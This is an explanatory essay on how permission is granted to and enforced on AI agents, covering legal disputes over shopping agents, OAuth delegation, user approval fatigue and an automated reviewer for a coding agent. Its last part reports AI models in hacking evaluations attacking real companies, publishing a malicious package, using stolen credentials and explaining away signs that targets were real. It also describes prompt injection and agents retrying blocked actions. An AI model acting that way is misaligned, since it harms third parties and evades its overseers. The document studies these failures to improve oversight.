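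Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout. Safari fills in a form the customer has chosen to open, but Perplexity's servers determine which pages the Assistant opens and which buttons it presses. In the August ruling, the court treated this difference as unimportant, at least on the facts it had.

Shortly after the June hearing, Orin Kerr discussed the case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), repeating his view that a person who borrows a password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. He once gave his assistant the password to an email account so she could collect his students' assignments, and he says that legally "she was me". By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password, then used LendingTree's website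 to make money for himself. Kerr thinks Rich's access was no more authorised than if he had guessed the password.

On this test, a shopping agent that does what its user asks looks like Kerr's assistant. But *Power Ventures* and *hiQ* together suggest that a website's objections matter when access requires a login, but not when the pages are open to everyone. The login in *Power Ventures* protected private messages, whereas many shops use accounts mainly to track customers or calculate delivery costs. Kerr thinks an important issue is whether such a login closes off a private space. For Amazon the answer may vary from page to page, because anyone can look at a kettle for sale, but only the customer should see their past orders and saved cards. The August decision left this issue undecided by ruling on access.

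The law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment published with McCarthy's August article, is uncomfortable with both sides' positions. He asks why the law should not support Amazon, which has made its wishes so clear, but he expects website owners to claim more than they need. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software for buying scarce tickets, even though ticket brokers operated the software. Goldman wonders whether, under the August reasoning, Ticketmaster could have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon could still win under other laws.

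### Testing Wu's "errand" rule

Wu thinks courts should ask whose task an agent is carrying out, regardless of which computer it runs on. If the task is the user's, courts should presume that the provider has the user's authorisation. The website could overcome this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own aims.

The rule comes from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent has authority to do what the other person asks and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. The English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834) made a master responsible for accidents his servant caused on an errand, but not on a "frolic" of the servant's own. Agency law treats a computer program as an instrument, so in Wu's version the provider is the servant, who might go beyond the errand.

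In Wu's view, a ban on agents restricts how customers shop but does not make the access unauthorised. In *Oracle v. Rimini* (2018), a support company used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download material that Oracle's customers were entitled to have. The Ninth Circuit found no breach of California's computer-crime law, because the customers could take the material anyway. Amazon could reply that how someone enters often matters in trespass, since a shop's customers may use the door but not the window.

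Some agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, run entirely on their provider's servers. When a customer asks such an agent for toilet paper, the provider's computer logs in to Amazon and buys some. Under the August reasoning, the provider may have accessed Amazon, in which case *Power Ventures* would require Amazon's permission. Under Wu's rule, the provider is authorised, just as it would be if the agent ran on the customer's laptop. This consistency is a good argument for the rule, because the customer makes the same request and Amazon receives the same order either way.

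But running the agent in the cloud can add a risk. The provider may need to store passwords or open login sessions for thousands of customers, and a thief who broke in could use them all. The errand rule doesn't account for this risk, although it might be a good reason for Amazon to refuse. Wu would leave Amazon to deal with such risks through its terms of service and technical blocks.

Suppose the agent also collects prices for a database that its provider sells. If it opens a hundred extra product pages, those visits serve the provider, and the errand rule removes its protection. Amazon might spot them in its own records. If the agent opens only the pages needed for the purchase and the provider keeps a copy of each, every visit serves both the customer and the provider. Wu's exception covers any use of the session beyond what the task requires, so it seems to include the copying. But the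 copying involves no additional access to Amazon, which probably wouldn't know about it unless a lawsuit forced the provider to disclose it.

Users of Perplexity's Comet browser filed a proposed class action against the company in November 2026, as Kim (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*. According to UA.News' *Perplexity sued in US over Comet browser privacy*, they allege that the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even when they had turned the relevant setting off and had not opened the assistant. If that is true, the collection was not part of any task they had given the assistant. But they had opened the pages themselves, so the wrong would mainly be to them and not to the websites, and privacy law fits that better than a law about entering computers.

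Prompt injection causes more trouble for the rule. Suppose a seller hides an instruction in a product description, and the agent buys an expensive kettle instead of toilet paper. Only the provider's own aims displace Wu's presumption, and the purchase serves neither the provider nor the customer, so the rule would treat it as authorised. Kerr's test would more sensibly treat it as unauthorised, because it requires the agent to be acting for the account holder. But applying that test means establishing why the agent bought the kettle, and Amazon's records would show an ordinary order.

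### How a credential records permission

Comet's Assistant used the customer's own login, so Amazon had no separate record of it. Many services offer an alternative called OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose the small firm's bookkeeper wants the AI assistant to read the firm's mail:

1. The assistant's software sends the bookkeeper to the mail provider's login page, along with its own name and a list of the permissions it wants.
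2. The bookkeeper logs in and approves the list.
3. The mail provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant includes in its later requests.
4. The mail server checks the token before it answers each request.

The token identifies the user (the bookkeeper), the client (the assistant) and the scope (reading mail but not sending it), and usually has an expiry time. Some tokens contain these details and are digitally signed, while others are random strings that the mail provider can look up. Either way, the provider can tell the assistant from the bookkeeper, a distinction Amazon says it could not make with Comet.

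OAuth resembles the rule in *Power Ventures*. The user has to approve the client, but the client's developers usually have to register it with the service first, and the service can refuse or cancel the registration. A shop that wants no agents can decline to offer OAuth. Its customers may then use agents that rely on an ordinary login, and the shop will know less about who is visiting than if it had let agents register.

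### When one agent hands work to another

It is harder to keep track of permission when several agents share a task. In the firm's chain of agents, the coordinator asks a payments helper to look up recent payments. There are three common ways to give the helper access, and each leaves the payment system without some of the facts:

| How the helper gets access | What the payment system can tell | What it cannot tell |
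|---|---|---|
| The coordinator passes on its own token | The bookkeeper approved the coordinator | A helper is using the token |
| The helper uses a credential of its own | The helper is making the request | The bookkeeper started the task |
| The coordinator exchanges its token for a new one | The helper is making the request for the bookkeeper | The bookkeeper asked only about this week's invoices |

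Passing on the token is simple, but it lets the helper do everything the coordinator can. A helper with its own credential can become a confused deputy, because the payment system checks the helper's permissions, not the bookkeeper's.

Exchanging tokens loses the least information. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set out a method for this in 2020. The coordinator presents its token and asks for a new one, which can identify both the bookkeeper and the helper and have a narrower scope. The new token can also list the agents that handled the task earlier. But under the standard, services must treat that list as information only and base their decisions on the current caller and the main details in the token.

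A service that read the whole list still would not find the bookkeeper's limit there. The bookkeeper asked for a summary of this week's invoices, but the payment system may offer only a scope called "view payments". In that case, the limit was lost when somebody translated the request into that scope, before any agent misbehaved. The coordinator could ask for a narrower token if one existed. But in the invoice example, it had read the stranger's email before it contacted the payments helper, so it was a poor choice to decide what the helper needed.

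### Withdrawing permission during a task

Permission can also end while an agent is working. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a one-hour token at ten o'clock and withdraws the approval at five past. If the mail server checks every request with the system that issued the token, the assistant's next request fails. This adds a query to each request, so many services check only the token's signature and expiry time. In that case, the assistant could go on reading mail until eleven.

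Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay. If a token lasts five minutes, the assistant must keep requesting new ones, and the issuing system can refuse. But the 2020 standard lets each system decide whether cancelling a token also cancels the tokens that other agents obtained in exchange for it, so the payments helper may keep its access after the coordinator has lost its own. Cancelling a token also does not erase what an agent has already read or reverse a payment it has made. Stopping the assistant at the wrong moment can cause an error, for example if it has paid a supplier but has not yet marked the invoice as paid.

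Agents can also keep running after whatever was supervising them is gone. If the coordinator crashes, or the bookkeeper closes the window, the helpers may still be running on other machines with their own tokens. Similarly, when a Unix program stops, the programs it started can keep running, and the operating system assigns them a new parent. A payments helper without a supervisor might keep retrying a payment with nobody left to receive its report. Nadella's authorised person, who can stop a model in the middle of a task, would have to be able to stop every helper too.

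Designers can make each helper's permission lapse unless its supervisor renews it every few minutes, but then a brief network failure may halt a legitimate job. The firm must also choose whose absence should end the task. For example, a bookkeeper might approve an assistant's sending payment reminders every morning, then leave the firm. The director may want the reminders to continue, because the bookkeeper approved them on behalf of the firm, which still wants them sent.

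### When one party permits and another forbids

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to pay a $300 invoice through the bank's website. The firm allows the assistant to pay up to $500, and the model provider's terms permit payments, but the bank's terms forbid customers to let software use their login. The assistant logs in and sends the same request that the bookkeeper would have typed. Even the most detailed record of its actions cannot show whether the firm's permission or the bank's prohibition prevails, because that depends on a rule about whose permission the payment needs.

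Some conflicts disappear if each party decides only about its own affairs. The bank can decide who connects to its systems, and the firm can decide which suppliers to pay. But Amazon would say its dispute with Perplexity is about who may access its store, and a customer could say it is about which software they may use for their own account. Both descriptions are accurate, so this rule does not settle the dispute.

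Programmers who combine several access policies must make the same choice explicitly. XACML, a standard language for writing such policies, offers one rule under which any refusal wins and another under which any permission wins. Letting any refusal win is usually safer for payments, because wrongly refusing a payment delays a supplier, while money sent by mistake may be impossible to recover. In shopping, the same rule would let a dominant shop keep out any agent that helped customers find lower prices elsewhere. An administrator can choose the rule within a single firm, but Amazon and its customers have no common administrator, so the choice falls to contracts, legislators and courts.

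## Whether permission can be written down before the agent acts

Even when a decision is the firm's alone, the director has to communicate it to the assistant before the assistant acts. The director can write rules beforehand, have a person approve each step, or let another model judge what the director would approve. Most agents use a mixture of these, because written rules don't cover every case, people stop reading the approval requests, and models misjudge what users have agreed to.

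### A rule for paying invoices

Suppose the director writes: "Pay invoices under $500 from known suppliers." The rule is short and gives the right result for most of the firm's post. It goes wrong in some ordinary cases:

| Invoice | Under the rule | What the director wants |
|---|---|---|
| $480 from a known supplier, with new bank details in the email | Pay | Telephone the supplier first, in case the email is a fraud |
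| $300 from a known supplier, sent again after the firm had paid | Pay again | Ignore it |
| $450 for a delivery of paper that never arrived | Pay | Wait for the paper |
| Three invoices of $400 for a single $1,200 repair | Pay all three | Ask the director |
| $510 from the cleaners, who usually charge $490 | Do not pay | Pay |
| $60 from the electricity company, which has changed its name | Do not pay | Pay |

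The director could amend the rule so that "known" means the supplier's name and bank account are on a list, and so that the assistant looks for a delivery note and an earlier payment before it pays. Each amendment deals with one case but relies on another record, which somebody has to keep up to date. The list of bank accounts will also delay payment to a supplier who really has changed banks. And because of what Hart called open texture, the director may have no view yet on whether a supplier under new ownership is still "known".

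Past payments also matter when an agent delegates a purchase or retries one. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Both helpers keep to their limits, and the user ends up with two items. The system can prevent this by making each helper first reserve the purchase, in a single step that only one of them can complete. A retry after a lost connection can cause the same double purchase. Ordinary software handles this by giving the repeated request the same identifier, so that the shop recognises it. But an agent may respond to the failure by making a new plan, such as splitting the order or using another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

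### Why nobody can list every permitted action

The director could instead list everything the assistant may do and forbid the rest. This is feasible for a fixed program, because its programmer knows which operations it performs. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible for agents, which can come up with actions that nobody thought to list. Even though the small firm's assistant has only a few tools, permission to send mail covers every possible message to every possible address. An agent may also learn which files it needs only after reading others, so a complete list would have to anticipate what it will find.

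Programming agents are even harder to limit this way, because they can run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users list commands that it may run without asking. Many users have put Python on the list. Since a Python program can do almost anything the user can, allowing Python comes close to permitting every command.

Ibrahim and Li would limit the resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Such a rule is easier to write, because a firm knows what its budgets are even if it cannot predict an agent's steps. But it also permits an edit that ruins a proposal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

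Even a written rule may have nothing to enforce it. Developers often give Claude Code standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 of these files and found 870 passages that appeared to be security rules. Under a strict standard, only about 4% of such rules had a built-in control that could apply the whole rule, and under the loosest standard about 16% did. Claude Code can block a particular command, so "do not run rails credentials" has a matching control. "Never commit secrets" does not, because the built-in controls check commands and file locations but do not search a file's contents for secrets. Nor can they apply a rule that allows a command only when the developer is releasing a new version. The search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files, and some teams may enforce their rules by other means.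 But nothing in the file shows a developer which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model following them.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a more complete way to write permission down. They define a delegation envelope, which is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action, in their sense, includes the operation, its object, its content, who performs it, with which tool and when. If *A* is the set of actions available to the agent, the envelope *D* is:

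*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*) }

In words, *D* contains every available action *a* that meets four conditions:

- **Semantic (σ).** The action fits the task that the user set. If the bookkeeper asked for a summary of the invoices, paying one does not fit.
- **Evidentiary (ε).** The action relies on sources that the firm accepts. The assistant takes a supplier's bank details from the firm's records and not from an email.
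- **Procedural (π).** The agent uses an approved method. It checks for an earlier payment before it makes a new one.
- **Institutional (ι).** The agent has authority to take the action. The firm lets the assistant pay up to $500 and reserves larger payments for the bookkeeper.

The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and has to ask at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must pass the decision to somebody else or do nothing.

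An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version that uses probabilities. The agent may take action *a* only if:

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as the seriousness rises. Suppose the firm requires 90% confidence for drafting an email and 99% for making a payment. If the assistant is 98% sure of each of the four conditions, and its doubts are independent, it is about 92% sure that all four hold (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). It may draft the email but has to ask before paying.

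Armesto and Kolb state two results. The first is that the envelope can only shrink if the conditions become stricter and nothing else changes. This follows directly from the definition, but it no longer holds if the revision also adds tools or actions. The second is that the envelope for a sequence needs a further condition on the steps taken together, even when each step is permitted. For example, a firm may let an employee draft payments and approve payments but forbid the same person to do both for one payment. A condition on the combined steps could also catch the duplicate invoice and the divided repair bill.

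The paper reports no experiments. It predicts that when a task is poorly specified, settling what the user wants will help more than giving the model extra time to think, but nobody has yet tested this with the paper's method. It also assumes that someone can supply a sensible confidence figure. A model that misreads an invoice may assign high confidence to its reading, in which case a 99% threshold gives little protection. The four conditions are still useful as a checklist, because a director who has to name the acceptable source for bank details will probably consider the risk of a fraudulent email before one arrives.

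### A clear rule that Anthropic could not check

A well-defined condition can be impossible to apply if nobody has the necessary information. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

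The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for all customers, including US citizens, whose access the order had not forbidden.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary about the models the day before the order. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls four days later, 18 days after they had taken the models offline. Access returned on 1 July, by which time Anthropic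 had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless programming requests more often.

The approval of 26 June was easier to apply than the original order, presumably because Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account. With a few months' notice, it might have been able to check passports too. Whether a company can enforce a rule therefore depends partly on what it has had time to find out. Similarly, the small firm's assistant cannot check whether paper has been delivered if nobody in the warehouse records it.

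### Asking a person at each step

If the director cannot foresee every case, the assistant can ask before each action. In its original setting, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

These figures alone do not show that users are careless. If only one request in a thousand were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. During the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in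 a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The testers had no work of their own to lose and Anthropic was promoting an alternative, so developers may do better on their own projects. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A person can read five requests properly, but by the three-hundredth harmless one is likely to click "approve" out of habit, so asking about more actions can make it easier for a dangerous one to get through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched the requests off, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. Requests are often hard to judge. For example, a request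 to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes no description of the action would be enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information the reviewer needs may lie outside the action. A $400 payment looks normal to a bookkeeper who does not know that the assistant has already made two similar payments for the same repair.

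Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for permission but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject many of those plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the difference still suggests that people read a plan more closely than one command in a long series. Experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They may be watching the work as a whole instead of answering each request.

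Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared all three approaches with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, others had a model review the actions, and the rest wrote rules in advance. The rule-writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

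The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than approval at each step, and about 14 points fewer than the model. But few of these failures came from the rules themselves, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 had run automatically.

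In this study, the people who approved every action did at least as well as the model, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than a model. The tasks may explain the difference, since Yan's participants made 18 decisions about everyday matters such as email and purchases, while the testers answered a long series of requests about computer commands.

### Predicting what the user would allow

A model can learn from a user's past decisions and make the next one itself. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share particular information with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. The researchers used 7,563 decisions from 181 participants to build and test a system that combined a language model with the choices of similar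 users.

The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69%, because participants had agreed to share in that proportion of cases. The system would have shared information in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the user had agreed. With a passport number, wrongly sharing it is much worse than wrongly withholding it. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident, but this left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user. Accuracy was also above 90% for about a third of users, but only 49% for one whose choices varied widely from one subject to another.

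The user's decisions may also be a poor guide. When participants in the study wrongly believed that a task required the requested information, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learns from these decisions will reproduce the mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the same concern about habitual approval, which software could wrongly treat as growing trust.

Other systems have a model write the rules for each task. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes several:

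- **Conseca** writes a policy for the task from information that its designers have marked as trustworthy.
- **MiniScope** looks at the agent's plan and selects permissions that cover it.
- **Progent** checks tool calls and their details against a policy, and needs approval to widen the policy.
- **Janus** applies the user's standing rules first, then passes the remaining cases to a model that can consult the user.

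These systems can bring an agent closer to least privilege, but each depends on a judgement that may be wrong. For example, MiniScope could choose exactly the permissions needed for a plan that sends the invoices to an outside service, when processing them locally would have needed fewer.

A model that applies such rules also has to know what each tool does. In a separate test in the study of user-written rules, Yan had a model sort 100 unfamiliar tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money, using only the tools' names and descriptions. The model identified the main consequence for 90% of the tools, but the complete set of consequences for only 69%. If the model overlooks that a tool deletes files, a user's rule against deletion will not stop the tool.

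### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code because so many users were approving everything or switching the requests off. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Another model now reviews actions in the user's place:

1. Some actions need no review. They include reading files, editing files within the project, and commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to run any code, such as a general permission for Python.
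2. A fast filter examines every other action and answers only "block" or "allow". Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, the model looks at it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it turns to the user.

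The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it directly. But the reviewer may lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When an agent hands work to a helper, the reviewer checks the instruction first, because every instruction looks to the helper as if it came from the user.

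Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user permits it. For instance, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic is trying to apply what the owner wants, using their words as evidence.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed nine of the 52 excessive ones (17%). Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's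 history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the system may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

Some models can judge permission much more reliably when it is explicit than when they have to infer it from a casual remark. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated reviewers pairs of cases in which the action was identical and only the evidence of permission differed. For example, a refund might be allowed under a current delegation and forbidden after someone had withdrawn it. Two reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly, but another let through 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

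Auto mode has also done well in comparisons with people. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the users who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways.

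### Two unwanted actions in 2,000

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, of which two are unwanted, and auto mode's measured error rates apply to all of them. The two unwanted actions produce 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 misses a day, or about one every three days. The 1,998 wanted actions produce 1,998 × 0.004 ≈ 8 false alarms a day. Anthropic also published error rates for the fast filter on its own, which blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of excessive ones:

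| | Fast filter alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted actions blocked each day | 170 | 8 |
| Unwanted actions blocked each day | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| Unwanted actions missed each day | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Blocks that are correct | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks are mistakes, because wanted actions outnumber unwanted ones by 999 to one. Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. The complete system decides 99.6% of actions correctly, but a system that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time.

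Over 250 working days, the complete system would let through 85 of the 500 unwanted actions, and the fast filter alone would let through 33. But anyone who checked the filter's blocks by hand would have to read about 172 a day to find two unwanted actions, and would probably soon start approving blocked actions out of habit. A person could carefully check the complete system's ten blocks a day, one or two of which would be unwanted actions. If the company instead asked someone to approve all 2,000 actions, and that person refused unwanted ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, nearly all the unwanted actions would go ahead.

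The calculation treats each unwanted action as a single attempt, but a blocked agent usually looks for another way. If each attempt at the same unwanted result had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The real figure may be lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to try to get round a block, and a reviewer that detects one attempt will often detect the next.

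A company could add another reviewer and require both to approve. If each missed 17% of unwanted actions, and their mistakes were independent, only about 3% would get past both. But each reviewer also adds false alarms. Jing and colleagues tried this with 1,215 requests governed by written access policies. The best model wrongly approved only one request, which would have let a user see a folder because he owned a document inside it. A second model corrected that mistake, but it also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had approved.

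## Whether AI agents recognise limits and keep to them

Reviewers would have less to catch if agents recognised the limits of a task and kept to them on their own. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many cases in which their agents failed to do this. Most happened during tests, and the published records are detailed enough to examine whether an agent misjudged an unclear limit or ignored a clear one.

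### Attacks on real companies

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by having a model break into a target machine and find a piece of secret information, the "flag". The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not say where it could look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

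In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Each incident involved a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not find the flag on its intended target. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive, the model downloaded users' details and deleted an account.
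- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software, because it expected the fictional target to install the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials from one of them to enter that firm's database.
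- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into a real company's systems, and stopped some time later, after recognising that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It later broke into an unrelated organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

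The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

### What changed Anthropic's mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) On this reading, the models believed, wrongly but arguably reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Their task was to attack something, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic website was not a clear warning. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

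This reading relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. By September Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw in the models both biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still considered the faulty set-up the immediate cause, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

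Much of the new evidence came from replays of the incidents:

1. Researchers cut the transcript of an incident at a chosen action.
2. They edit what the model has just read, for example by adding a sign that a website is real. For comparison, they also leave some copies unedited.
3. The model continues from that point many times, because its output varies from one attempt to the next. In longer replays, another model makes up the results of its tool calls.
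4. Another model counts how often the harmful action occurs.

If an edit changes how often the model attacks, the edited fact probably mattered to its behaviour. The method does not depend on the model's account of its reasons. But each replay starts partway through a run, often after it has already gone wrong, and the made-up results may not resemble real ones. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

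The September findings are less flattering to Anthropic than the July ones, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the company was still assessing its own models. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's November report on Anthropic was about a separate subject, how far AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

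### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

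Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled results as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

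The gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt. The prompt said there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to interpret the same evidence differently. The replays are harder to explain this way. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

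When a line in the tool output stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The model therefore seems to have treated anything short of certainty as permission to continue. Researchers also interrupted the run to ask whether real people might be affected. When the model conceded some chance of harm, they asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A human tester who thought there was a 10% chance of attacking a real company would have had ample reason to stop.

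Other replays tested what happens when somebody states the limit. A message from the user reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The reminder worked well if it was the last thing the model had read, and much less well after a few more turns of the model's own activity:

| Model turns between the reminder and the test | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
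| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. It is a bad sign for long tasks. The Mythos 5 run had more than 1,800 actions, so for most of it, a scope stated in the opening prompt would have appeared many actions earlier. But a model that read the limit at the start might never have formed the plan, and these replays could not test that.

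Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. These tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

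Opus 4.7's reasoning, by contrast, described the company's website as real and its users as real people. The model still assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name. Zhou and Zhang warn against inferring permission from availability in this way.

When researchers interrupted the attack to ask whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model always answered that the authorisation did not. The wording of this question strongly suggested the answer, so the result shows only that the model could reach the right conclusion with help. Without help, the question of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning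 in 1.5% of replays.

The replays separated signs that the site was real from signs that the attack was unauthorised:

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
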